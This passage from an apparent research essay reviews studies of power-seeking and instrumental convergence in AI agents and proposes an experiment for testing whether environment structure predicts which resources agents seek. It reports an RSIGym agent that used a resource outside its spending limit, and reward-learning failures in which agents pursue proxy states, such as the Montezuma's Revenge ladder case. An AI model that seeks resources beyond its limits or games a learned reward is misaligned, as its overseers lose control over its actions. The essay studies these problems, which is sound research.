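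The judges flagged power-seeking too often, so Azarm and colleagues used human labels to correct the rates. The corrected rate for all power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5% across models. The judges detected power-seeking every time the prompt explicitly asked for it, so the low rates probably don't come from a failure to recognize it. However, an agent that acquired exactly what it needed would score zero, even though it sought those resources as a means to an end. The categories were again fixed in advance.

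Training can change the results even when the tasks stay the same. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, on the same 76 prompts. For the version that had learned only from example answers, a judge model classed 19 responses as instrumental. The count rose to 35 early in a later stage of training, when the model was rewarded for answers that a program could check, and fell to 9 in the final version.

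The prompts cover six preset categories, and the closest to resource acquisition are hacking computer systems and the model running copies of itself. The test also records only what the model writes, not whether it acquires any resources. A second judge model agreed with the first on only 55% of responses for the version at the peak, compared with 88% for the final version, so the size of the rise is uncertain. Alparslan and colleagues found a similar fall from start to finish in a larger model of the same family. A prediction based only on the situations in the prompts would have been the same for every version.

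In all these experiments, the researchers decided beforehand what would count as a resource. The nearest thing to an exception comes from *RSIGym*, a 2026 environment for testing AI systems that do AI research. It had a spending limit, and its developers excluded one run because the agent had used a resource outside that limit. It doesn't appear that anyone planned this as a test, so the agent may have found a resource that nobody had listed. A single run can't show whether most agents would do the same.

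### Wanting something only as a means

Even if an experiment found that nearly every agent collects energy, the agents might value energy for its own sake rather than as a means. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. During training, when it needed keys to open chests, an observer could easily have thought it valued keys only as a means.

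People's choices are ambiguous in the same way. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she likes them, the assistant should cook them more often, but otherwise it should look for healthier ice cream.

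The problem affects a common method of training AI systems, in which people choose between two short clips of behaviour and a program infers a reward function from their choices. A person who thinks ahead will also care about where each clip ends. Marklund and colleagues model the probability that she prefers clip $h$ to clip $h'$ as

$$P(h \succ h') = \sigma\big(R(h) + V(s) - R(h') - V(s')\big).$$

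$R(h)$ is the reward within the clip, $V(s)$ is the future reward she expects from its final state $s$, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. The common method leaves out both $V$ terms, so it counts expected future reward as reward within the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the method learns $V$ plus a constant if every comparison is between two single moves from the same state and the comparisons link all the states. It then rewards the agent for being in a state with high expected future reward, even if that reward never arrives.

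Even a small error of this kind can be disastrous. In their example, an agent waits in an ordinary state worth 0 until it can enter an intermediate state worth −1. It can then move to the goal, which has a large reward, after which it must return to the ordinary state and wait again. If the goal is worth 20 and the average wait is 100 steps, each round takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step.

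Suppose the learned reward function wrongly gives the intermediate state a reward of 1. Under this function, going round earns about 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1. The agent therefore stays there forever, and the person it works for gets −1 at every step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion between reward and expected future reward has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

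A real case comes from an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and the learned reward function gave the agent credit for climbing. The agent stayed on the top rung and never finished the level.

An agent that learns from human choices might hoard money or energy because people already believed those things were useful and the training method turned their belief into a goal. Its behaviour would then match a list of predicted resources, but the match would not show that the agent had worked out what its environment made useful.

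Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a partial remedy in which we keep the $V$ terms and learn $R$ and $V$ separately from people's choices. This remedy depends on the formula describing people's choices well. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating $R$ and $V$ perfectly may be too difficult, and in their example even a small mixture causes trouble.

An experimenter can also make a resource useless and see whether the agent still seeks it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did this by comparing useful and useless permitted shortcuts. Agents almost never took the useless ones, which suggests that they took shortcuts mostly as a means to something else. The agent that collected keys would probably have failed this test. But the test requires knowing what the resource is useful for, so an experimenter who doesn't know the agent's final goal can't be sure she has removed every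 use.

### Testing whether structure identifies resources

The proposal below for directly testing a structural definition combines the arguments above, but the design does not come from any of the works discussed.

1. Give a program the table of states, actions and transitions without any names, and have it rank what agents could acquire.
2. Publish the ranking before training any agents.
3. Ask people who haven't seen the ranking to choose a wide variety of goals, and train a separate agent for each.
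4. Let each agent gain or give up the ranked items at known costs, and compare its choices with the ranking.

The rankings discussed so far disagree even in the workshop, so an experiment could favour some of them over others.

| Ranking method | Ranked first |
|---|---|
| Bundles lost with one unit, flags in one colour | Energy |
| Bundles lost with one unit, flags in three colours | Paint |
| Empowerment over five moves | Paint |
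| Positive price for most objectives, flags in one colour | Energy |

For example, among agents with random utilities for bundles, those with a preference between keeping a unit of energy and keeping a unit of paint should favor the energy by seven to three. Of 50 such agents, about 35 should therefore keep the energy, compared with about 25, give or take three or four, if both were equally useful. Only about one agent in five has a preference, so the experimenters would need a few hundred agents to detect the difference.

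However, this version would mostly check arithmetic. If the goals come from a known distribution and the agents act optimally, the experimenters can calculate the result without training anything. They would learn more by using tasks that people give to AI systems, and agents that learn imperfectly. The choice of tasks would still be an assumption about goals, but nobody would have used it to make the ranking. A ranking that predicted well for several unrelated collections of tasks would show that structure is informative about the goals agents are likely to have. If it predicted well for only one collection, its success would probably depend mostly on the goals in that collection.

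The experimenters would need controls. Renaming energy would show whether language models respond to the word or to what energy does. Recording the colours of flags without rewarding them would show whether a ranking changes when behaviour doesn't. Making an item useless partway through would reveal agents that had come to seek it for its own sake. The program should also be able to leave some pairs unranked, such as the blocker and the dial, because whether most agents choose one or the other depends on how their goals are distributed.

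A search found no experiment of this kind. The closest precursor seems to be POWERplay, a set of software tools that Harris developed at Gladstone AI in 2022. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), POWERplay measures incentives to seek power in reinforcement learning, including in environments with several agents. Experimenters could use such a measure to rank the resources, but they would have to fix the ranking in advance and compare it with what trained agents acquire. A first version in an environment the size of the workshop would need very little computing power.
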